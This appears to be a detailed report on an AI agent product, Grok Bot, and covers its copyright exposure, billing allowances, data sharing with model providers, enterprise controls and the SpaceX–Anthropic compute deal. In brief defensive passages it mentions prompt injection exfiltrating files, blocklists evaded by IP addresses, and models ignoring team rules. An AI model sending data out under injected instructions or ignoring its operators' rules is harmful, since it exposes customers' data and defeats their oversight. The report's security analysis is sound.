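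### Lawsuits and licences

The three largest record companies, Universal Music, Sony Music and Warner Music, sued Suno in June 2024, alleging that it had copied their recordings to train its models. Suno argued that this was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without a licence.

Warner settled in November 2025 and agreed to license music to Suno. Under the deal, Suno planned to introduce licensed models in 2026 and retire its older ones. It also planned to stop free users from downloading songs and to limit paying users' monthly downloads. Such limits would matter to Grok Bot, because a Bot needs the audio file to put a song under a video. Brody's July post mentioned an upcoming "partner powered model", which suggests that Suno had not yet completed the change. Universal and Sony did not join Warner's settlement, and their case was still open at the end of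 2025.

Film studios have made similar claims against Midjourney. Disney and Universal's film business sued in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. They object to Midjourney's use of their films in training and to the images it generates, which they say include recognisable copies of characters such as Darth Vader. Midjourney has also argued fair use. These cases, too, were open at the end of 2025.

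The legal claims about training are mainly a risk for Midjourney and Suno. A user would notice if a court order or settlement forced either company to withdraw a model or restrict downloads.

Users themselves can face legal claims over a Bot's output. If a Bot draws a famous cartoon character and a bakery prints it on its bags, the studio could sue the bakery. Grok Bot reduces this risk by blocking trademarked names, but xAI advises users who are blocked to describe the subject in their own words and try again. A description can still produce a recognisable character, so the user has to check the picture as well as the prompt.

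The Grok Bot terms contain no promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over generated work, although some AI companies offer one. The terms make the customer responsible for actions that include "invoking tools", and limit Cursor's liability to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A business that wants protection for generated pictures or music would need it in its main agreement or a separate contract.

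## How outside models are metered and paid for

Grok Bot users pay for a subscription with a weekly allowance, which the Bot's work uses up. They do not pay Anthropic when a Bot calls Claude. When the allowance runs out, the Bot stops unless the user pays for more. SpaceX has not published the size of the allowance in dollars or tokens, but one user's figures from August imply about $200 of AI use a week on a $20-a-month plan.

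### Plans, allowances and extra charges

SpaceX sells Grok Bot through two generations of plans. On 12 October 2026 it launched the X Subscription, which combines Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X Premium. People with older plans can switch or stay where they are. Cursor's *Plans and billing* set out these arrangements in early November:

| Plan | What the Bot uses first | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
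| X Subscription: Premium, Super or Ultra | A weekly pool shared with Cursor and the Grok apps | The user spends prepaid credit |
| Older Cursor plans: Pro, Pro+ or Ultra | A weekly allowance for Grok Bot alone | On-demand charges, if the user has turned them on |
| SuperGrok, SuperGrok Plus, SuperGrok Heavy or X Premium+, linked to a Cursor account | A weekly allowance for Grok Bot alone | On-demand charges, if the user has turned them on |
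| Older Cursor Teams plans | The allowance for the member's seat | On-demand charges, which are on by default |
| Free trial | A usage credit that lasts up to seven days | The user has to subscribe |

Enterprise customers arrange access through their account managers. On the older plans, allowances from two subscriptions do not combine. Cursor Ultra and SuperGrok Heavy, for example, are the same tier, so someone who pays for both gets no more Grok Bot usage than someone who pays for one.

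SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) prices Premium at $30 a month, Super at $100 and Ultra at $200. The $8 Plus plan does not include Grok Bot, but SpaceX states the other plans' usage as multiples of Plus usage. Premium has 4 times as much, Super 15 times and Ultra 50 times. Ultra therefore gives 12.5 times as much usage as Premium for less than 7 times the price.

On-demand usage lets a Bot keep working after the weekly allowance runs out, and Cursor adds the cost to the user's bill. The user can set a monthly limit, but a Bot that is already working can exceed it to finish its job. If on-demand usage is off, the Bot waits for the weekly reset. X Subscription customers instead buy credit in advance and can have it topped up automatically.

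The free trial measures work in agent steps and tokens, so one long job can use up the whole credit, which Cursor does not restore. The trial never turns into a paid plan, whereas introductory offers in Apple's App Store do unless the customer cancels.

Cursor staff warned in the thread *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool* that a spending limit of zero may not protect promotional or referral credits. In that thread, zayadur reported losing $275 in credits, about $100 of it before the weekly meter reached 75%. In another thread, *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand*, a staff member said the only reliable protection was to watch the meter and pause the Bot near 100%.

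### Does the shared pool cover Claude?

SpaceX describes the X Subscription's pool as Grok model usage. Cursor's *Usage and limits* states that the pool covers Grok and Composer models, and that customers pay for third-party models from prepaid credit at API list prices. If that rule applied to Grok Bot, a Bot running on Opus 5.5 would cost extra from its first message.

Cursor's general rule about third-party models probably doesn't apply to Grok Bot. According to Cursor's billing page for Grok Bot, the Bot draws on the weekly pool first and uses prepaid credit only when the pool is empty. The page lists no exception for outside models. The third-party rule makes more sense for people who choose Claude themselves in Cursor's editor, since Grok Bot users have no model picker. Cursor should spell this out, because a customer who reads only the general page could reasonably expect a separate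 charge for Claude.

### Cloud Agents have a separate bill

Cursor told HarryMunro that when a Bot starts a Cloud Agent, conversations with the Bot use the Grok Bot allowance, while the coding agent uses the regular Cursor plan.

The older Cursor plans have two monthly pools for regular use, one for Cursor's own models and one for other companies' models. A Cloud Agent running Opus 5.5 would draw on the second, at Anthropic's prices. On the X Subscription, the same agent would spend prepaid credit.

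This difference affects the common advice to pass coding work to Cloud Agents. Staff gave that advice in the forum thread *Grok Bot Ultra users*, where olegdater had used 99% of a week's allowance in three days on the $200 Cursor Ultra plan. They also recommended running routines less often and starting a fresh chat for each task, which leaves the model less history to reread. Using Cloud Agents helps on the older plans because it moves the usage to another allowance. On the X Subscription, a Cloud Agent running Grok 4.7 uses the same weekly pool as the Bot, so there is much less to gain.

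The dashboards have made the split hard to follow. In *Custom model usage keeps rising when exclusively using Grok or Composer*, staff told snowmead that Grok Bot was one of the main reasons the pool for other companies' models kept shrinking. But in *Web agents consume both Cursor models and other models spending*, a thread started by shyyko.serhiy, a user found the Grok Bot entries listed under Cursor's own models. Neither report fits the explanation that Grok Bot has a separate weekly allowance.

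### What the models cost

Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens for Opus 5.5 and $20 per million output tokens. Cursor, which sells Grok 4.7 for SpaceX, charges $2 and $6. Both models also have a faster version at twice the price.

Suppose a Bot reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 during a job. With Opus 5.5, the input costs $0.80 and the output $0.40, for a total of $1.20. With Grok 4.7, the input costs $0.40 and the output $0.12, for a total of $0.52.

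Caching narrows the gap. Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens when Opus 5.5 rereads text from its cache, while Cursor charges $0.50 for Grok 4.7. In olegdater's records, cache reads made up about 84% of all tokens. If 84% of the input in this example came from the cache, the costs would be:

| Model | Without caching | With 84% of input cached |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | $1.20 | $0.56 |
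| Grok 4.7 | $0.52 | $0.27 |
| Grok 4.7, fast version | $1.04 | $0.54 |

These figures leave out any charge for saving text to the cache and assume that both models use the same number of tokens, which they rarely do. Even so, Opus 5.5 costs about the same here as the fast version of Grok 4.7, and the Grok model in zayadur's August log was a fast version. Claude can compare better still on very long requests, because Cursor at least doubles Grok 4.7's rates above 256,000 tokens.

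Outside customers pay list prices. SpaceX's cost for Grok is the computing power the model uses, but it has to pay Anthropic for Claude, possibly at a discount.

### The $69.94 case

The best public clue to the size of the allowance is a Cursor forum thread, *Is Grok Bot usage separate from Cursor plan?* After a Cursor Pro user had tried Grok Bot for a day, Cursor's dashboard listed $69.94 of usage as "Included in Pro", and the app's meter showed 35% of the weekly allowance used. The user calculated that the full weekly allowance would be worth about $200 ($69.94 ÷ 0.35 = $199.83).

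The posts are undated, but the exchange took place between 11 August 2026, when Grok Bot launched, and 31 August, the date of a saved copy of the thread. It was probably towards the end of the month, because Pro subscribers did not have access at launch.

The user worried that the $69.94 had used up the $20 of credit that Pro included each month for other companies' models. A staff member replied that it hadn't, because Grok Bot had its own weekly allowance. The user could still choose those models in the editor, the staff member said. The dashboard showed both products together because they shared an account and billing. With on-demand usage off, the Bot would stop at the limit.

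The staff member called the percentage meter the accurate measure of Grok Bot usage and did not comment on the $200 estimate. That estimate assumes that the dollar figure reflects list prices and that the meter rises in proportion to it. The first assumption is reasonable, since Cursor says it charges the model makers' published rates without a markup. The second is less certain, and one reading from one account is not enough to test it.

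### Does Claude use up the allowance faster?

In late October, xAI's security guide stated that "billing follows the serving model" and that customers' usage records showed which model had answered each request. This probably means that a request to an expensive model cost more than the same request to a cheap one. If so, and if a Pro allowance was still worth $200, the example job would use 0.6% of it with Opus 5.5 and 0.26% with Grok 4.7, before caching. A user could run about 167 such jobs a week with Opus 5.5 or 385 with Grok 4.7.

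By 23 November, xAI had removed the sentence about billing, and usage records no longer separated the models. Cursor may have moved to a single rate for all Grok Bot work, or it may still charge by model but no longer show the details. A single rate would have a precedent in Cursor's editor, where requests in the router's Cost mode count as Cursor-model usage whichever model answers.

If Cursor still charges by model, users can't choose a cheaper model for an easy job, and they can no longer see when an expensive one has used up their weekly allowance. A SuperGrok Heavy subscriber in olegdater's thread had asked for that choice after using 70% of the Grok Bot allowance in two and a half days but only 6% of the Grok allowance.

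### Does SpaceX subsidise Claude?

SpaceX has not announced a subsidy for Claude. The subsidy is inferred from the gap between what subscribers pay and what their usage would cost at list prices. Willison, in *cursor clarifying our pricing*, gave the price of Cursor Pro as $20 a month in July 2025, or about $4.60 a week. If the price was the same in August 2026, a subscriber who used the whole $200 weekly allowance got usage worth about 43 times what they paid. If Claude had done all that work, SpaceX would have needed a discount of almost 98% from Anthropic to break even on that customer.

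The more expensive plans also look generous. olegdater's records showed about 284 million tokens over two days, which took the meter from 65% to 99%. If the 16% of tokens that were not cache reads were all input, which is cheaper than output, those two days would have cost about $230 at Opus 5.5's list prices and $210 at Grok 4.7's. Both exceed the $200 monthly subscription. The thread does not make clear which models olegdater used, and a cheaper one would lower the figure. But the similar totals show that usage can be worth far more than the subscription price even without Claude.

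In August, a user in zayadur's thread reported usage for Claude alone, with 52 million Opus tokens at 38% of a week's allowance. Anthropic's stated price cuts imply that Opus 5 cost $0.50 per million tokens for cache reads, so the total would be $26 even if every token was a cache read. On a $200-a-month plan, 38% of a week's subscription is about $17.50. However, the user's credits were also draining, so the user may have paid for some of the Claude usage themselves.

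SpaceX may not lose money overall by giving heavy users a generous allowance, because many subscribers use little of theirs. At list prices, though, it would break even only if the average Pro subscriber used no more than about 2% of a $200 allowance, and the same subscription also has to pay for Cursor's editor.

Musk has since confirmed that the finances were poor. On 1 November, he told a user whose allowance had run out four days early that the cost of serving Grok Bot "was unsustainably high relative to revenue" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*). The service had reached 800,000 paid weekly users in early October, twice as many as in September, and Musk had told analysts that people were using it more each week. Unlike new subscriptions, heavier use of a fixed-price subscription adds costs without adding revenue.

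Musk's admission is strong evidence that SpaceX was subsidising Grok Bot as a whole, but weaker evidence that Claude was a reason, since he did not blame it. The timing is consistent with Claude being a reason, because he posted less than four weeks after Opus 5.5 reportedly became the model behind every Bot. But Opus 5.5 is usually cheaper to run than Opus 5, so the switch could have reduced the bill for work Claude was already doing. SpaceX also earns money by renting computing power to Anthropic, but Claude requests still cost it money.

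The allowance may now be smaller than in August. Over the Halloween weekend, some users saw their meters jump from 50% to 100% overnight. TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) described this as a usage cut, and Сизов (2026), in *Ілон Маск обмежує ліміти Grok Bot через «неприйнятно високі» витрати*, took Musk's reply as confirmation that the jump was not a glitch. But IBTimes UK's *Grok Bot Users Say Limits Hit 100% Overnight* (2026) noted that Musk had not explained whether the cause was lower limits, a change in accounting or a display error. His use of "was" suggests that SpaceX had already acted to reduce the cost. If it did so by cutting the allowance, a Pro subscriber can no longer count on $200 of usage a week.

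## Customer data and company controls

When a Bot runs on Claude, Anthropic can receive anything the Bot reads during the job, including emails, files and web pages. Anthropic has agreed not to keep this data in most cases. A company that uses Grok Bot cannot choose which model providers receive its data, and by early November Cursor had dropped a partial promise to respect customers' lists of approved models. Administrators on the Enterprise plan can still switch the service off or screen what goes to the models, but those on the self-serve Teams plan cannot do either.

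### What a model provider can receive

A language model works only with the text and images in each request, so if a user asks about an email, Cursor has to send the email's text to whichever company runs the model. xAI confirms that model requests include the user's prompts and the material a Bot gathers, such as web pages and results from connected apps.

In the unpaid invoice job, the first request contains little more than the user's question. The second also contains the Gmail search results, and the third adds the page from the accounting website. If either includes other customers' invoices, the provider receives those too.

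| Data | Does the model receive it? |
|---|---|
| The user's messages and the conversation so far | Yes |
| Emails, documents and records in connected apps | Yes, if the app returns them to the Bot |
| Web pages, command output and screenshots | Yes, when the Bot uses them |
| Files on the hosted computer | Only if the Bot reads them |
| Access tokens for connected apps | No |
| Saved passwords | No |
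| A list of the user's saved logins, and their saved contact details | Yes |
| A saved payment card's number and security code | Yes, in chats in the Grok Bot app |
| A password typed into an ordinary chat | Yes |

The provider can also receive the words of people who don't use Grok Bot. According to xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises*, Bots can join and transcribe calls on Google Meet, Zoom and Microsoft Teams. A client on such a call may not have a Grok Bot account or know which company's model processes the transcript.

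More than one provider can receive data from the same job. The model behind Auto Review receives the proposed actions it evaluates, and that model may come from a different company than the one running the Bot. If the Bot requests an image, the image generator receives the description and any reference photos.

### Passwords and payment cards

When a website asks for a login, a Bot first looks in Vault, Grok Bot's store for passwords and cards. It then tries a connected password manager, such as 1Password, and finally asks the user to fill in a secure form. All three methods keep the password hidden from the model, and a separate masked card does the same for API keys. These protections don't cover a password that the user types into the chat or leaves in a file that the Bot opens.

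The documents disagree about how Grok Bot handles payment cards. On 25 October, xAI wrote that a Bot handed the computer to the user for payment steps. By 12 November, Cursor's security FAQ said that software filled in saved cards without the model seeing them. In an update on 23 November, xAI confirmed that the model can see saved cards in chats in the Grok Bot app.

The newest statement is also the most specific, so it is the best one to rely on. It means that card details can reach Anthropic if Claude is running the Bot. xAI advises anyone who wants to approve each payment not to save a card, which also keeps the card number away from the model. Team Bots cannot use Vault.

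### Privacy Mode

Privacy Mode is a setting in the user's Cursor account. When it is on, neither Cursor nor the outside providers may train models on the customer's data.

Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* stated in June that, with Privacy Mode off, Cursor could store prompts and users' actions and use them to train its models. It could also share prompts with an outside provider when the user "explicitly" selected one of that provider's models. Grok Bot users never select a model, so it is unclear how that condition would apply to them. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a July revision that removed a footnote limiting this sharing to accounts created after 15 October 2025, so people with older accounts may have lost an exemption.

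Privacy Mode is on by default for Enterprise teams, and a team's setting overrides its members' individual settings. People with individual plans should check their own setting.

Cursor's *安全* ("Security"), a partly Chinese copy of the company's security page from 16 April, describes how the setting worked in its code editor:

1. Each request carried a marker showing whether Privacy Mode was on. If the marker was missing, Cursor assumed that it was.
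2. Cursor sent the request to one of two nearly identical copies of the service. The copy for Privacy Mode had most of its logging disabled.
3. That copy checked the marker again.
4. For members of a team that enforced Privacy Mode, Cursor's servers applied the team's setting even if the marker showed something else.

Cursor wrote this four months before it released Grok Bot, so the details may differ now. But xAI gives the same fallback for Grok Bot as well. If Cursor cannot verify the setting, it does not train on the data.

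Privacy Mode does not stop Cursor from storing data. Under an older, stricter setting, Privacy Mode (Legacy), Cursor never stores a user's code. Grok Bot requires data storage and does not support the Legacy setting, so a company that uses it has to give up that protection before enabling Grok Bot.

Enterprise administrators can have Cursor delete messages and unused computers after 30 to 365 days, and unused Bots after 60 to 365 days. All three options are off by default. They are also new, since xAI's October guide said that companies could not set their own retention policy. After a customer leaves, Cursor must delete or return the data within 30 days of a written instruction.

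### Zero Data Retention and flagged content

Under Zero Data Retention, the model provider processes the prompt, returns an answer and stores neither. Grok Bot relies on Cursor's existing agreements with its providers and has no retention control of its own.

Suspected abuse is an exception. Providers may run classifiers, programs that look for prohibited or dangerous content, and may store flagged data for investigation. According to Cursor's June page, each provider then deletes the data under its own policy, so customers have no single deadline for deletion.

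A classifier can flag a request even if the user writes nothing suspicious. Suppose an office manager asks a Bot to sort the morning's email, and one message contains instructions for making malware. The classifier could flag the request because of that message. If the request also contained 20 ordinary emails from customers, the provider could store those too.

The agreements also cover less than they used to. In May, Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance* promised Zero Data Retention with "all providers", including Anthropic. By mid-November, it applied the promise only to "most models" and named Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as exceptions. Anthropic stores these models' inputs and outputs so that software and people can review them for harm, but does not use them for training.

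In Cursor's other products, Enterprise teams and anyone with Privacy Mode on can't use Fable until someone approves the data retention. An administrator's approval covers the whole team.

Opus 5.5 is not among the exceptions, so Anthropic should not keep a Bot's requests to it unless a classifier flags them. xAI tells Grok Bot customers that model providers do not keep prompts or outputs. That statement would be false if Bots used Fable on the same terms. This may be one reason Bots run on Opus even though Anthropic has a stronger model, but neither Cursor nor SpaceX has said so.

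### Are Anthropic, Midjourney and Suno on the list?

Cursor's subprocessor list limits which outside companies can receive a Bot's requests, but it does not show which company handled a particular request. Cursor's privacy policy of 11 October directs business customers to a list on its trust site, according to ConductAtlas.

An earlier list, in the 16 April copy of Cursor's security page, includes Anthropic, with a Zero Data Retention agreement. It also includes OpenAI, Google, xAI and three companies that host Cursor's own models, but not Midjourney or Suno.

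This is good evidence that Anthropic was already handling Cursor customers' data in the spring. It is not useful evidence about Midjourney and Suno, because Cursor then sold only coding tools and had little use for a music generator. Customers can check the current list for both names, and the presence of either would be the first documentary sign that SpaceX had gone ahead with that part of Musk's plan.

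Cursor's list of companies that receive prompts changes as its suppliers change. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed 12 November 2026 as the date OpenAI would stop supplying models to Cursor. A copy of Cursor's data guide from 15 November still listed OpenAI. Either OpenAI was still supplying models or Cursor had not updated the page.

### US data residency

Every Bot's hosted computer is in the United States, but the model may run elsewhere. In April, one of the companies hosting Cursor's own models had servers in Canada, Tokyo, the United Arab Emirates and Europe as well as the United States.

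For customers who enrol, Cursor's US data residency programme keeps model processing, other data processing and storage in the United States. On 25 October, xAI warned that the programme did not apply to Grok Bot by default, but a copy of Cursor's FAQ from 2 November listed Grok Bot as included.

Only Enterprise customers can enrol in the programme. Cursor's account staff set it up for one team at a time, which can take two weeks, and eligible models cost 10% more. Cursor had no equivalent programme for Europe in November.

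Some data can still leave the country. Connected apps run wherever their owners host them, so the promise does not cover a CRM (customer database) with servers in Ireland. Sign-in goes through another company, WorkOS, in every region. Cursor also makes no guarantee about links that users share outside the team, or about where commands that start a Cloud Agent from Slack or the web come from.

Data residency does not restrict which companies receive customer data, because Anthropic can process it in the US. Only some models are eligible, so residency may narrow the choice, but the customer still cannot pick among them.

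### How the allowlist rule changed

Enterprise administrators can give Cursor a model allowlist, a list of models that their staff may use. xAI's security guide changed its account of how this applies to Grok Bot within a month:

| Subject | Copy stored on 25 October | Version updated on 23 November |
|---|---|---|
| Model allowlist | Grok Bot honours it by default, but Cursor does not guarantee enforcement | It does not govern Grok Bot |
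| Serving model | Usage analytics show the model for each request | Usage pages show only "Grok Bot usage" |
| Screening of model inputs | No data-loss-prevention hooks | Inference hooks, in beta |
| US data residency | Does not apply by default | Available to customers who enrol |

In October, a company that had approved only Grok models could expect its Bots to avoid Claude, though without a guarantee. If a Bot used Claude anyway, the company could find out from its analytics, which also showed "failovers", where Cursor had switched to another model because the first was unavailable. By 23 November, the company could neither prevent a Bot's request to Claude nor see it afterwards.

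The rule had changed before the guide's November update. The 2 November copy of Cursor's FAQ already answered "No" to the question of whether a company could restrict Grok Bot's models. Eight days earlier, the copy on xAI's website had said only that enforcement was "not guaranteed". Cursor may have changed the rule during those eight days, or the two websites may have given different answers in October. The October security guide said that Grok Bot would follow the list by default, but the October FAQ did not.

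It is also unclear whether Grok Bot's behaviour changed or only its description did. If Lauren's statement of 7 October was true of all Bots, then more than two weeks before the October copy, Cursor was already ignoring any allowlist that excluded Opus 5.5.

Companies with an allowlist see a notice about this when they enable Grok Bot. Those that enabled it in October agreed to a weaker statement, that Grok Bot might not follow the list. The documents do not mention a new notice for existing customers, so these companies should check the current terms.

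Neither xAI nor Cursor explains in these documents why it manages the choice of model itself. Musk's promise of the best model for each task suggests one reason, since a list of approved models that excluded the best one would prevent this. The need for failover is another possible reason. If a company approved only one provider and that provider had an outage, the company's Bots would stop working.

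These are good reasons for Cursor to choose the model by default, but weaker reasons to deny the choice to a company that would accept an occasional outage or a poorer result. They also do not explain why Cursor stopped showing customers which model had answered, since a record made afterwards would not affect which model was chosen.

### What administrators can still control

The September release described in xAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) added controls over access, networks and auditing. Most of the important ones require the Enterprise plan:

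| Control | Plan | Default | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching Grok Bot on or off | Enterprise | Off until an administrator enables it | Teams customers have no switch, and Grok Bot starts on |
| Network policy | Enterprise | Bots can reach every destination | It does not control the model provider |
| Inference hooks | Enterprise, in beta | The company has to set them up, and they block nothing at first | They check what goes into the model, not what the Bot does |
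| Audit logs | Enterprise | Cursor records them automatically | They contain no prompts, answers or Bot actions |
| Action Recording | Enterprise | Off | It records actions without their full content |

### Switching the service off

An Enterprise administrator must turn Grok Bot on before anyone can use it, and can limit it to certain groups of staff. Turning it off blocks every member but keeps their hosted computers. Deleting the data requires a separate tool.

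On the Teams plan, every member has access to Grok Bot from the start, and the administrator cannot turn it off. xAI names two exceptions where Grok Bot stays off, which are teams on an old request-based plan and teams on Privacy Mode (Legacy). A team already using the Legacy setting can therefore keep Grok Bot off by leaving that setting unchanged.

A company's switch also does not cover an employee who pays for Grok Bot personally and signs it into a work account. Cursor has a device policy that blocks personal accounts on company computers, but it describes the policy for Cursor in general, so a company should test whether the policy also stops someone signing into the Grok Bot app.

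### Why a network policy does not choose the provider

A network policy controls which destinations a Bot's hosted computer can reach. The administrator can allow everything, allow everything except up to 50 blocked sites, or allow only listed destinations. But data leaves Grok Bot by three routes, and the policy fully covers only one:

- **From the hosted computer to a website.** The policy applies when a Bot opens a page in its browser or runs a command that uses the internet.
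- **From Cursor's servers to a connected app.** A list of allowed destinations covers this route only if the administrator also turns on "Apply to MCP servers", which is off by default. Blocked sites cover it without that switch.
- **From Cursor's servers to the model provider.** The policy does not apply, because the request never passes through the hosted computer.

If a company blocks Anthropic's website, its Bots cannot open the site, but they may still use Claude. Sending a Bot's web traffic through the employee's own computer does not change this, because the model requests still leave from Cursor's servers.

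The policy still helps prevent leaks, since a strict list of allowed destinations can stop a prompt injection from sending files to an unapproved site. The list of blocked sites is much weaker, and xAI describes it as best effort because a request to an IP address can get around it. Blocking a connected app does not block the same service's website, so an administrator who wants to keep Bots out of a service has to block both.

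### Inference hooks

An inference hook is a checkpoint between Grok Bot and the model. Before each request reaches the model, Cursor sends a copy to a security server that the company runs or rents. The model runs only if the server allows the request.

Suppose a company wants to keep its client Alder Foods away from all AI models and has its server deny any request containing that name. An employee asks a Bot to draft replies to the morning's emails:

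1. The first request contains only the employee's instruction, so the server allows it.
2. The Bot searches Gmail and finds a message from Alder Foods.
3. The next request contains that message. The server denies it, and the model does not receive the email.

The job stops partway, but the client's email has not reached a model provider. A simple rule like this would miss an email that never mentions the company's name, and it could miss a name that appears only in a screenshot unless the server can read text in images.

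New hooks start in "Shadow mode", which logs the requests the server would have denied but lets them through. This is a sensible way to test the rules, but a hook blocks nothing until an administrator changes the mode. Hooks also do not check a Bot's actions, so the company still needs Auto Review and a network policy. If the company rents the server from a security vendor, that vendor also receives everything the company's staff send to Grok Bot.

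A company can use the server to exclude one provider only if each request identifies the provider, and xAI's security guide does not specify whether it does. If Cursor includes the provider's name, the server could deny requests to Anthropic and allow those to SpaceXAI's models. Without the name, the server can filter requests only by content, so any rule that blocks sensitive data would apply to every model.

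### Audit logs and Action Recording

Audit logs record administrative events, such as who enabled Grok Bot, created a Bot or changed a routine. According to Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring*, the logs never contain prompts, an agent's output or generated code. They also don't include the commands a Bot ran or the pages it visited.

Cursor logs every change to Privacy Mode, so a company can show a client that the setting stayed on during a project. It also logs changes to the setting that permits models without Zero Data Retention. Administrators can export these logs or have Cursor stream them to their own security software.

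Action Recording logs each tool call the Bots make and its outcome, web page addresses and Auto Review's decisions. It leaves out screenshots, typed text and message content, and removes secrets from recorded commands. Cursor keeps the records for 90 days, and a company that wants its own copy has to set up an export. xAI's description of Action Recording does not mention the serving model, so the records probably do not replace the information Cursor removed from the usage pages.

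In October, xAI also described an optional export of the full text of prompts and replies. The November security guide no longer mentions it, although Cursor's audit logs still include an event for turning on such an export. A company that needs complete transcripts would need to ask whether the export still covers Grok Bot.

### A contract that forbids one provider

A hypothetical accounting firm on the Enterprise plan has a client whose contract forbids the firm to send the client's data to Anthropic. The firm wants to use Grok Bot for its other clients.

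Several related settings do not stop Grok Bot from sending customer data to Anthropic. An allowlist that excludes Claude restricts the models staff can choose in Cursor's editor, but not the models Grok Bot uses. Blocking Anthropic's website does not block the model requests. Privacy Mode and Zero Data Retention limit what Anthropic may do with the data after receiving it, but the contract forbids sending it at all. US data residency does not prevent that either.

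The firm can get better protection by keeping the client's data away from the Bots:

- **Limit access by group.** A Bot generally has no more access than the person it works for. If only staff who cannot open the client's files may use Grok Bot, their Bots cannot open the files either.
- **Check the shared Bots.** A Team Bot brings its owner's apps and files into colleagues' chats, so its owner should not have connected the client's folder. By default, people in the firm's Slack workspace can also use some Team Bots without belonging to the Cursor team. The firm should turn this off, or someone who works for the client could paste a document into a chat.
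- **Add an inference hook.** The server can deny requests that contain the client's name, tax number or account numbers. This catches some mistakes, such as a forwarded email, but the firm should not rely on it alone.
- **Stop Bots from starting Cloud Agents.** xAI describes hooks only for Grok Bot's own model requests, so a hook may not check what a Cloud Agent sends. Bots can start these agents unless an administrator prevents it.

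These steps together still leave some risk, because an employee can type the client's figures into a chat. If the contract allows no risk, the firm has to turn Grok Bot off or get a written commitment from Cursor about which providers it will use. xAI tells companies whose contracts restrict subprocessors to contact their account team, but it does not promise that the team can exclude a provider.

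A firm on the Teams plan has no group limits, hooks or off switch, so it would have to rely on instructions to its staff, move to Enterprise or stop anyone who handles the client's work from using Cursor. It can also add a team rule that applies to every Bot, such as "never open files from Alder Foods", but xAI describes these rules as guidance, which a model can misread or ignore.

Choosing a different model would not help if the contract named SpaceX instead of Anthropic, because every Grok Bot request passes through Cursor's servers, and SpaceX owns Cursor.

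## The business relationship between SpaceX and Anthropic

SpaceX and Anthropic are each other's supplier, customer and competitor. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX to train and run Claude, and expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. SpaceX buys access to Claude for Cursor and Grok Bot, on terms that neither company has published. The two also sell competing language models and coding tools.

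When a Bot running on Opus 5.5 reads an email, Cursor sends the text to Anthropic, which might process it on a GPU (the type of chip that runs AI models) that SpaceX owns. SpaceX would then be paying Anthropic for the answer while Anthropic paid SpaceX to use the chip. The request could instead go to another supplier's data centre. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built to divide its work among chips at several cloud companies.

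Anthropic pays SpaceX far more than it receives from SpaceX. Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users in early October. Even if each used $200 of Claude a week at list prices, a deliberately high guess, SpaceX would owe Anthropic about $700 million a month, less than a quarter of what Anthropic pays for computing power.

### The Colossus agreement

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026).

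Musk once called Anthropic "evil", as Dellinger recalls, but each company could solve a problem for the other. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80 times. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) links the resulting shortage of computing power to usage limits that had frustrated customers. SpaceX had trouble using Colossus 1 for Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that mismatched chips and slow connections made it hard to link the site to SpaceX's other data centres.

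SpaceX published the price in its prospectus for investors, SpaceX's *S-1/A*. By then the deal also covered part of Colossus II, the newer data centre where SpaceX was training Grok 5. The companies have since enlarged it:

| When the terms appeared | Price | Maximum total | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May, announcement | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| June, SpaceX's prospectus | $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs | Roughly $45 billion by May 2029 | Early November 2026 |
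| September, draft of Anthropic's prospectus | Not reported | $84.5 billion | After three months' notice |
| 26 October, Anthropic's prospectus | About $3.1 billion a month at full capacity | $120.5 billion, ending in 2029 | Early April 2027 for one agreement, late May for the other |

The September figure comes from a Reuters report cited in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the June and October terms and works out the exit dates. Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, but under the October terms neither can give notice before January 2027 on the first agreement or March 2027 on the second.

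At the June price, Anthropic paid about $3,850 per GPU per month. Musk wrote on X that the original deal was a 180-day lease and that SpaceX had asked for the short term. Investors had reason to care, because a customer that can leave after six months is worth much less than one committed for three years. Campbell points out in *Elon Musk's Very Loud IPO Quiet Period* that the prospectus should have included this detail from the start, and that SpaceX added it later.

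The published terms cover only computing power and set no conditions for Claude's use in Grok Bot. Under them, Anthropic keeps all rights in its models and data, so SpaceX gains no claim to Claude by hosting it. SpaceX has to buy access as other customers do. However, SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June that it did not have to file the contracts, so outsiders cannot check them for unpublished clauses.

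The maximum total rose by $36 billion between the September draft and the October prospectus, around the time Musk announced that Grok Bot would use Claude. No published document connects the two decisions, and Anthropic's demand for computing power is enough to explain the increase, though both could have been part of the same deal.

### How much each company relies on the deal

SpaceX had revenue of $14.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 34.5% of it from a single client listed in its report as Customer B. Bloomberg identified Customer B as Anthropic. If that is right, Anthropic paid about $5 billion in the quarter, and all other customers, including Starlink subscribers and buyers of rocket launches, paid about $9.5 billion. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as all other customers combined paid in the third quarter.

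Google also rents a large amount of compute from SpaceX. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) puts Google's deal at $920 million a month from October 2026. At full rates, the Anthropic and Google contracts would together bring in about $12 billion a quarter. This is consistent with *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), which reported on 26 November that SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting out compute.

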